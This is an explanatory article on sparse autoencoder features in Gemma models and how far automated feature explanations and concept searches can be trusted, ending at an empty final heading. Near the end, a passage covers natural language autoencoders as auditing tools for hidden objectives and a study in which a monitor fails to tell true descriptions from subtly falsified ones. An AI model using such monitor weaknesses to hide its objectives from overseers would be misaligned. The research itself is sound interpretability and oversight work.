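# Finding sparse autoencoder features for a concept, and how far automatic feature explanations can be trusted

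## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it means to look one up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each entry in the set is a feature, and many features activate on a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of plants or the names of superheroes. A single language model can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers have a second language model write a short explanation of each one. To find where the model represents plants, someone can then search the explanations for "plant". The search's accuracy depends on how well the explanations match the features' behaviour.

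### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that appears in many SAE studies, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at any depth is a running total of what the earlier blocks contributed. Researchers call this the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Gemma Scope* as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, which makes it a natural place to look for concepts.

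The 2,304 numbers do not each have a readable meaning, because individual neurons tend to activate in unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual hypothesis about the cause, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is that a model represents each concept as a direction, a fixed vector that can be added to the total in varying amounts. The model would then fit in far more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A 2,304-dimensional space has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If the hypothesis holds, the meaningful directions do not line up with the individual numbers, so researchers need a method to find them.

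### The autoencoder and its scale

Let x be the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. The SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and training sets the values of all four. The encoder turns the 2,304 numbers of x into a longer list z, in which each entry z_i is the activation of feature i on that token. The function f replaces low values with zero. In Gemma Scope, the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, f uses a separate learned threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

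The decoder rebuilds the vector from z. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, d_i, a list of 2,304 numbers. The second equation can therefore be written as x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …, where features with zero activation add nothing to the sum. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) puts these directions in the rows of the matrix instead.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE to minimise

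‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₀ is the number of features with a non-zero activation, and λ sets the price of each active feature. The penalty is there because reconstruction alone would settle very little. With 16,384 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, endlessly many combinations reproduce the same x, and most of them use thousands of features at once, so that no single feature means anything in particular. The penalty favours combinations with few terms. The bet behind it is that any one token involves only a handful of the concepts a model can represent, so a short and accurate description of x will tend to be a description in terms of those concepts. It remains a bet. The formula rewards accuracy and brevity, and Chanin and colleagues found cases in which the briefest description splits a concept in a way that no person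 would.

Each SAE covers one place in one layer of a model. The narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 features each, and there is one for the residual stream after each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a search tool for these 425,984 features. A feature's number is only its position in one SAE's list, so feature 983 at layer 4 is unrelated to feature 983 at layer 5. Identifying a feature also requires the SAE's width and sparsity setting, because Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for the same place. Their main release has more than 30 million features across three sizes of Gemma 2, many of which, they note, probably overlap. Neuronpedia, an open platform that hosts these features with their explanations, offers search over more than 50 million directions as of October 2026, including those from SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 and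 Gemma 4 models.

### Activation, decoder direction and explanation

When researchers speak of "the plant feature", as they often do, they can mean that the feature activates on text about plants, that adding its decoder direction makes the model write about plants, or that an explanation of it contains the word "plants". Each of these can be true without the others.

The encoder determines when a feature activates, and anyone can observe this by running text through the model and reading off z_i. The decoder direction, which later layers receive as part of the residual stream, determines what the feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They projected each decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to list the tokens it most directly promotes. Their input score is the share of a feature's top-activating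 tokens that appear among the first 20 on that list. Their output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the promoted tokens.

Two of Arad and colleagues' examples from Gemma 2 have very different input and output scores. Feature 9508 at layer 8 activates on variants of the word "primary", and its direction projects onto the same word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no notable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. An input score of 0 shows only that the tokens on which a feature activates differ from the tokens it promotes, not that the feature is meaningless. In a sample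 of 100 features per layer, few scored high on both. Features in the first half of the model mostly scored high on input, and those in the last third mostly scored high on output, while those in the layers between scored low on both.

The explanation is a third thing, an English description written by a language model (the explainer), usually after reading the top-activating examples, which are the passages of a reference corpus where the feature's activation is highest. Such an explanation describes what activates the feature, so it can be accurate and still leave out the feature's effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on competitive business and financial text and, when amplified, promotes the concept of war. Together, the activating text and the effect suggest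 "trade war" or "bidding war". An explanation written from the activating text alone would mention competition and finance, so a search for "war" could easily miss the feature.

To see how common such gaps are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two explanations for each of 100 Gemma Scope features, one written from activating text and one from promoted tokens. The two were similar for 41%. For 23%, the explanation from promoted tokens was a more general version of the other. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The comparison covered only explanations that had passed a test against the feature's behaviour, so poorly written explanations are unlikely to account for most of the differences.

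In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as a hypothesis about a feature. They class an explanation as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and ask for evidence that it predicts when the feature activates on text the explainer has not seen.

### Looking up a concept

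To search explanations by meaning, researchers use a text-embedding model, a network that turns any piece of text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

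Suppose a toy embedding model produces three numbers per text. It assigns (2, 1, 2) to the query "plant", (2, 2, 1) to the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics" and (−2, 2, 1) to the explanation "names of football clubs". Each vector has length 3; for the query, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The similarity between the query and the plant explanation is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89, and between the query and the football explanation it is (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0. Doubling every number in a vector would change neither result, because similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. Real embeddings are much longer, and the OpenAI model that Li and colleagues used produces 3,072 numbers per text.

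The embedding model is a separate network from Gemma, and its vectors have nothing to do with the residual stream. It compares one piece of English with another. A concept lookup is thus a chain of two links:

- **Query to explanation.** The wording of the explanation has to mean what the person searching meant.
- **Explanation to behaviour.** The feature has to activate where the explanation fits, and not elsewhere.

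Embedding similarity measures only how closely a query matches an explanation. If someone shuffled all 425,984 explanations at random among the features, a search for "plant" would return the same explanations with the same scores, but attached to the wrong features.

Either link can fail while the other holds. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, searched Gemma-2-2b's features for "fox" and, across layers, got features related to Fox News. Those explanations may be perfectly accurate, but they are not about the animal. The opposite happened in Li and colleagues' demonstration, where the query "plant" led to feature 983 at layer 4, with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". The explanation matches the query, but one of the passages that strongly activated the feature used "plant"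 to mean a factory. Li and colleagues concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word itself, though it is also associated with the botanical meaning. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but Yan and colleagues name their own tool's heavy dependence on the quality of the explanations as a key limitation.

### Precision and recall of an explanation

An explanation can be wrong about a feature's behaviour in two ways. The feature may not activate on some texts the explanation fits, or it may activate on texts the explanation doesn't fit. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all the texts the explanation fits and on no others. They studied single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but their definitions also apply to SAE features. To use them,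 we can sort the texts in a collection by whether the explanation fits and whether the feature activates. This table shows invented counts for a collection of 200 texts.

| | Feature activates | Feature does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation fits** | 40 (correct) | 10 (error that lowers precision) |
| **Explanation does not fit** | 20 (error that lowers recall) | 130 (correct, but counts in neither measure) |

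Precision is how often the feature activates on texts that fit the explanation: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80. Recall is how often the explanation fits texts that activate the feature: 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67. The passage about a factory belongs in the lower left cell and lowers recall, because the feature activated on it but the explanation does not cover it. An explanation as broad as "English text" would have nearly perfect recall but very low precision.

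Both figures depend on which texts go into the table. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of both years, the explanation's precision is 0.50. In a random sample from a large corpus, "2001" may not appear, and the explanation will then look flawless. Top-activating examples are even more one-sided because they all come from the left-hand column, where precision errors cannot appear. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, make the same point about a hypothetical "harmful requests" feature: reading the requests that activate it cannot reveal the harmful requests that do not. They add that a text can fall in the upper right cell either because the explanation is too broad or because the feature fails to activate on relevant text that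 even a perfect explanation would include.

Some papers use precision and recall the other way round. Chanin and colleagues start from a concept, such as "this token starts with S", and treat the feature as a detector of it. Precision is then the share of the feature's activations that fall on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature activates. By these definitions, the table above gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. One of their examples is feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE, which activates on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". In their terms, this miss lowers the feature's recall, whereas in the terms of Huang and colleagues it lowers the precision of the explanation "starts with S". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 for the table under either convention, so a reader can interpret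 an F1 score without checking which convention the paper uses.

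## How feature explanations are written

The quality of an explanation is limited by the material the explainer has, which is usually a handful of top-activating examples. Newer methods start from the feature's decoder direction instead. They use less compute per feature and make different kinds of errors.

### From a corpus to a phrase

Researchers first automated this work for single neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model, recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token, and gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to SAE features, using 49 examples per feature from different levels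 of activation. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a similar approach on features of its Claude model.

The procedure has kept its shape since. Neuronpedia produced its explanations of the Gemma Scope features in these steps:

1. It ran 36,864 segments of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in all, through Gemma 2.
2. It recorded each feature's activation at every token.
3. For each feature, Neuronpedia kept the passages with the highest activations.
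4. It put several of these passages into a prompt, together with information about which tokens the feature had activated on.
5. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, answered with a description of the common pattern.
6. Neuronpedia stored the answer, usually one short phrase, under the feature's number.

Researchers mark the tokens in different ways. Bills and colleagues listed one token per line with its activation beside it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, left the text readable and put double angle brackets around the activating words. Its samples bracket "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", so an explainer can see that the feature activates on idioms. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also emphasised tokens within the text, but cut each passage to 32 tokens,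 which they warn makes features with complex activation patterns harder to recognise.

The model that writes the explanations has changed more than the procedure. GPT-3.5 wrote Neuronpedia's early explanations for Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2b, from only a few passages per feature. GPT-4o mini later wrote the explanations for Gemma Scope. In May 2026, the post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 for a Gemma 3 feature. The quality of an explanation on the site can therefore depend on when Neuronpedia generated it.

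A feature that never activates on the corpus gets no explanation. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text, about twice as much as Neuronpedia. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When they switched to a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. In the SAEs with about 16,000 features, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times on the original text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider SAEs learned more features specific to particular kinds of text. A search for a rare concept could therefore find nothing because the corpus lacked the concept, even if the SAE has a feature for it.

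Explaining features has become much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. At Claude's prices, writing a million explanations cost $3,400, while scoring them the older way, which had a model predict an activation for every token, cost $96,000. With GPT-4o mini, writing a million explanations cost $160. At that rate, one explanation for each of the 425,984 features in Li and colleagues' search tool would have cost about $70, not counting the cost of running the corpus.

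### What the choice of examples does to the explanation

Suppose a feature activates in 2,000 passages of the corpus and the explainer receives the five with the highest activations. It is then working from 0.25% of those passages, all from the top of the feature's activation range. The explanation can include details that the five passages share by chance, and it will leave out whatever else activates the feature but doesn't appear in them.

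EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If all five passages shown to the explainer contain "don't", its explanation will miss "won't" and have low recall. Because the explainer is shown no passages where the feature is inactive, it could also write "the word 'stop'", which has high recall but low precision. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024) describes a real case from Gemma 2B, where feature 11866 activates most strongly on "compile" and weakly on some of its synonyms. Neuronpedia's explanation correctly identified it as a "compile" feature, but the strongest examples contain only that word, so they don't show the synonyms.

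EleutherAI tested whether drawing examples from the whole range of activation produces better explanations, using GPT-2 features and Llama 3 70B as the explainer. It compared explanations written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples, from a sample of the top 200, from a random sample of all activating examples, and from a mixture. The explanations from top examples were too narrow and scored worse than those from the whole range. Some of that advantage comes from the test, because EleutherAI also drew its test passages from the whole range, and it acknowledges that this match should raise the scores.

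Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from a feature's top examples were concise and specific, and described the strongest activations accurately. Explanations from a wider sample covered more of the feature's activations, but sometimes fitted the strongest ones less well, and some were too broad to be informative. One explanation from their pipeline, for a feature at layer 0, begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any English sentence. Weak activations may be part of the reason, since EleutherAI observed that they tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents. For someone searching by concept, a narrow explanation at least gives the query something definite to match, though it may leave out much of what the feature does.

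EleutherAI had several models explain 350 GPT-2 features and a human explain 35. Larger models wrote better explanations, the open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' explanations resembled the human's. Prompting the explainer to reason in steps, or giving it activation values and the tokens that the feature promotes, did not significantly raise the scores. With these additions, the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations. Paulo and colleagues likewise saw no significant gain from step-by-step reasoning with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These results are for explainers from 2024, and EleutherAI suspected that the size of its model, or the compression used to run it, was partly responsible. Stronger explainers may make better use of the extra information.

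For some features, the activating passages contain no pattern. In Pythia, a small model, EleutherAI found a feature that activates on function words and punctuation. The explainer could not find a pattern in the passages. After it received a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its explanation to fit them.

### Projecting the decoder direction onto the vocabulary

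That list of promoted tokens requires no corpus. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model rescales the final residual-stream vector and takes its dot product with each of these vectors. The results are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Vocabulary projection puts a feature's decoder direction d_i through the same step:

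w = W_U · LayerNorm(d_i)

LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The calculation requires no training and only one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what the layers after the SAE do with the direction.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned these token lists into explanations by giving GPT-4o mini the top and bottom 50 tokens. They also devised TokenChange, which, unlike the first method, includes the later layers. They ran 32 random passages of 32 tokens through the model, fixed the feature at a high activation, and measured the average change in each token's logit. They then gave the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Both methods are output-centric, meaning they describe how the feature affects the model's output.

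To compare these explanations with the example-based kind, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tests on features and neurons from four models, including 4,160 features from Gemma 2. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read an explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. This test is easy to pass, because one strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

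Example-based explanations scored higher on the input test and output-centric ones generally scored higher on the output test, with gaps that reached 15 to 30 percentage points. But for residual-stream features in Gemma 2, an explainer given both token lists and no passages came within 3.5 points of the example-based explanations on the input test. Explanations that combined passages with token lists did best overall, scoring 6 to 10% higher than the best single method on both tests for Gemma 2. The one exception was on neurons of a Llama model, where explanations from the research organisation Transluce beat every combination on the input test. Transluce had generated several candidate explanations per neuron from examples and kept the one that best predicted the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy and found that the output-centric methods were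 sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt.

The token lists also helped find inputs that activate features the example-based pipeline had missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that were "dead" in Neuronpedia's data, meaning that nothing in the corpus had activated them. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from the output-centric explanations and assembled another 1,450 sequences from the listed tokens. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the residual-stream features, but for only 9.1% of the features from SAEs on feed-forward blocks. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt that worked was a single listed token after the marker that opens a text, so many "dead" features were not hard to activate.

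Vocabulary projection is limited because some features do not correspond to any group of tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how many do. They called a feature semantic if its top 10 tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its logits concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. The shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied the thresholds. In both Gemma models, the share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

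When Liu and Deng projected the encoder weights of Llama's features instead of the decoder weights, they found by far the most semantic features in the early layers. The encoder weights show which tokens activate a feature. A token list from the decoder would have made the same early features look meaningless.

Liu and Deng checked their classification against a Llama judge that was not shown the results. The two agreed closely about which lists were coherent (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). Liu and Deng also switched off individual features and measured the effect on the logit of the token each one promoted most. Switching off a semantic feature had a larger effect than switching off a comparable non-semantic one in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. A coherent list is therefore good evidence of what a feature does to the output, but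 by these thresholds roughly three quarters of Gemma 2 features don't have one.

### Asking the model about its own feature

A decoder direction has the same number of entries as the model's residual-stream vectors, so researchers can insert it where a word's vector normally goes and ask the model what the word means. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko and colleagues used a prompt like "What is the meaning of the word X?". At layer 2, they replaced X's residual-stream vector with the decoder direction multiplied by a scale, then let the model complete the answer. They trained nothing and used no passages or outside explainer.

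The main difficulty was choosing the scale. If it was too low, the model gave contradictory answers, apparently because the signal was too weak. If it was too high, the answers became uninformative, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The best scale also differed from feature to feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues used two measurements to find it. The first was the cosine similarity between the feature and the model's state at layer 16, at the end of the prompt, which indicates whether the model has picked up the signal. The second was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which tends to rise when the model's answers become too general. Neither was reliable alone, but a weighted combination often ranked the best scale among its top three.

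The researchers tested the method on half of the layer 6 features of Gemma 2B. They generated 32 answers per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and dropped features for which the model seemed to pick up little signal. A Llama model then judged whether the answers agreed with Neuronpedia's explanation. Agreement was 51% with all 32 answers and 54% with the top three. To find out whether the answers or the explanations were right when they disagreed, the researchers checked 100 disagreements from the 32-answer set-up by hand, once leniently and once strictly.

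| Finding among 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only Neuronpedia's explanation is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right answer is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

In more than a third of the cases, both explanations were correct and the judge was wrong to see a disagreement, so the 51% understates how often the methods agree. Whether self-explanation is the better method depends on how strictly its explanations are read, and the researchers were comparing their own method with explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote. They claim only that the two methods make different mistakes, not that self-explanation should replace the example-based procedure.

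One typical mistake is to describe word meanings when the feature responds to spelling. Feature 14054 activates on words that start with "Char". When asked what the feature means, the model gave definitions that seemed to belong to particular words, such as a gift (for "charity") or something charming. A reader could not work out the spelling pattern from these definitions. A second prompt, which asks the model to repeat X four times, sometimes recovers the token itself.

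A related tool, described in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, overwrites the embedding of a rarely used token with the feature's vector and prompts Gemma 2B for a typical definition. It then follows the five most probable next tokens at each step to build a tree of definitions. The tree for a feature about mental images and insights was clearly on topic, while the tree for one about brief remarks was only loosely relevant. The post gives examples but no scores, and many of its successes required adjusting the settings by hand.

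### Training a model to explain directions

If a model can sometimes describe an inserted direction without practice, training should make it better at it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to do this. The prompt is always the same, and the feature's decoder direction is the only thing that varies. At a chosen layer, they add it to the vectors of several tokens in the prompt:

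h′ = h + α · n̄ · v̂

Here h is a token's vector, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and n̄ is the average length of the vectors at those tokens. With the default α of 0.2, the added vector is a fifth of that average length. Meng and colleagues left the layers up to the point where this vector is added unchanged, so that the direction kept its meaning, and trained the later layers to produce the feature's explanation. They trained on up to 48,000 explanations from Neuronpedia that a judge model had filtered for coherence, specificity and support in the examples.

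A judge compared the model's explanations with Neuronpedia's on features the model had not seen in training. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the explanations agreed on 56.1% of 1,000 features that had passed a strict quality filter. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 features from the start of the SAE's list, which the SAE's training method prioritizes. Without training, the same model's agreement was between 1 and 3%. With only 1,500 training examples, agreement on the 1,000 filtered features was 41.3%.

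Training also made agreement much less sensitive to the scale α. On that test set, agreement stayed between 53 and 56% for every α from 0.1 to 1, and dropped to 16% only at 0.01. In the results with 12,000 training examples, model size and layer mattered far more than scale.

| Gemma 3 model | Agreement at the earliest layer tested | Agreement at the latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.6% (layer 7) | 4.2% (layer 22) |
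| 4 billion parameters | 35.2% (layer 9) | 10.0% (layer 29) |
| 27 billion parameters | 49.2% (layer 16) | 20.2% (layer 53) |

Meng and colleagues think late layers do worse because the model has less computation left after the direction enters, although each layer also has a different SAE with different features. Vocabulary projection showed the opposite pattern in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, where its explanations were poor in early layers and improved with depth. The two methods may therefore complement each other, but none of these studies compared them on the same features.

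The trained model also worked on a second, narrower SAE for the same layer, with 65.9% agreement on the strictly filtered features. To use it on features from the smaller models, Meng and colleagues learned a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. The 27-billion-parameter model explained the smallest model's features slightly better than the smallest model did (17.4% against 14.7%), but it explained the 4-billion-parameter model's features worse than that model did (32.1% against 39.4%).

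Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect measure of whether an explanation is correct. In one case, Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's was "forever". The feature activates on the word "forever" in the passages, so the trained model's explanation was closer. Such cases are hand-picked, and there is no count of how often they occur. The test features had also passed a filter for coherent examples, so agreement on a random feature could well be lower.

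The training data is a deeper problem. Meng and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid explanations that merely summarise passages, yet they trained the model on such explanations. Where Neuronpedia's examples don't show half of a feature's behaviour, the model learns to leave out that half too. Meng and colleagues accept that the model may inherit errors, and suggest that better training data could come from other methods. SAEExplainer, a similar tool developed at the same time by He and colleagues, was trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

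### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders do not depend on existing explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in 2026, in work that Anthropic published, to translate a model's internal state at one token into English. They were not designed for SAE features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they work. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

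Before this joint training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style, because nothing in the reconstruction goal requires readable English. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the mean activation. Always returning the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

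Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B an SAE feature's vector (its decoder direction) instead of a full activation. The verbalizer sometimes wrote a reasonable explanation that matched the feature's top-activating passages, and sometimes one that resembled the example-based explanation. Lin and Chanin trained nothing new, reported no counts, and called the trial "super unscientific". They also gave existing explanations to the reconstructor and compared its outputs with the features' vectors. The matches were almost always very poor. One likely reason is that the verbalizer and reconstructor both trained on full activations, which combine many features, whereas a feature's vector is a single component. Lin and Chanin suspect that the vector has to be moved closer to the model's activations.

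Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal itself. In an October 2026 paper, they argue that a description can contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about it. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words on which a state activates, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model's purpose is to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the stated purpose would not lower the score, and a false purpose would lower it only as far as its wording changed the reconstructed vector.

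The original paper's experiments support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. True claims helped the reconstruction most, but false claims related to the text also helped, more than unrelated false claims did. The trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing.

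The best evidence against the objection comes from editing descriptions. In one experiment, the description of a model composing a couplet mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the word in the description had evidently captured something that influences the output. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but argue that the change in the model's behaviour confirmed the description, not the reconstruction score, because a wrong description that picked out the same activation would have scored just as high.

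*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor model could use reconstruction to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. When the false account described a different activation, the monitor chose the true one in all 320 comparisons, across 40 conversations. When the false account was a fluent version of the true one with one, two or four claims falsified, the monitor chose correctly only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise reports a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

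Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that descriptions contain invented details, and they recommend reading them for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that other means are least available where people most want the tool, for instance to detect a hidden objective. Researchers have since tried to reduce false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, instead of reproducing a single one, slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping the gain in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,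 also reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens. They found that long training can make descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks. Mossing co-wrote the original paper, but the new one is not presented as a reply to Šekrst and Geld.

The objection is easier to deal with for SAE features than for hidden objectives, because anyone can check a claim about which texts activate a feature by running new text through the model and reading off the activation. Lin and Chanin have not reported such a test for the verbalizer's explanations.

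## How a concept query is matched to feature explanations

Once every feature has an explanation, the features for a concept can be found with a text search over the explanations. The calculation is short. Search tools differ in how many matches they keep and how they present them. Most errors come from the wording of the queries and explanations.

### The search and its cut-off

Most of the work happens once, in advance. The tool passes every explanation through a text-embedding model and stores the resulting vector e_i for feature i. When someone types a query, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the tool computes the embedding similarity to every stored vector:

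s_i = cos(q, e_i)

It then sorts the features by s_i and keeps those at the top. A top-K rule keeps the K features with the highest similarity, so the user gets K features even if the SAE has none for the concept. A threshold rule keeps every feature whose similarity is at least some value t, so the list can be empty or contain thousands of features, depending on the query.

Queries and explanations have to go through the same embedding model, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large in ConceptViz, which represents each explanation as 3,072 numbers, or about 1.3 billion numbers for their 425,984 explanations. Even so, queries stayed fast in their tests with up to a million features.

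### Three tools

Neuronpedia's explanation search compares a phrase with the explanations of all the features the site hosts. On the page for Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE* release, users can limit the search to a release, a model or particular SAEs. A separate function, "Search via Inference", is described by Neuronpedia as running a text through the language model and returning the features that activated most on it. Typing "plant" into the explanation search returns features that an explainer described as being about plants, while the inference search returns features that activated on the word "plant". The explanation search does not run the language model, so it also works for releases like Chanin's, for which Neuronpedia has not enabled inference.

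ConceptViz also takes one phrase at a time. It plots how similar the 2,000 closest features are to the query, just under half a percent of the total. The shape of the plot shows whether a few explanations stand out or hundreds fit about equally well. GPT-4o suggests other wordings for the query. The tool also uses the top matches to rank the model's layers.

Yan and colleagues built their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, for whole lists of concepts. One list, THINGSplus, has 1,448 human-curated concepts in 53 categories, such as "panda" under mammals and "breadsticks" under food. The other, which they compiled with a language model, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. For each concept and each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers, the tool retrieves matches through Neuronpedia and by default keeps those with a similarity above 0.5. It searches wider SAEs than ConceptViz does, with about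 65,000 features per layer. THINGSplus alone produces 37,648 combinations of concept and layer. Mismatches can easily go unnoticed because nobody will read the explanations for that many combinations.

### A query that finds the wrong feature

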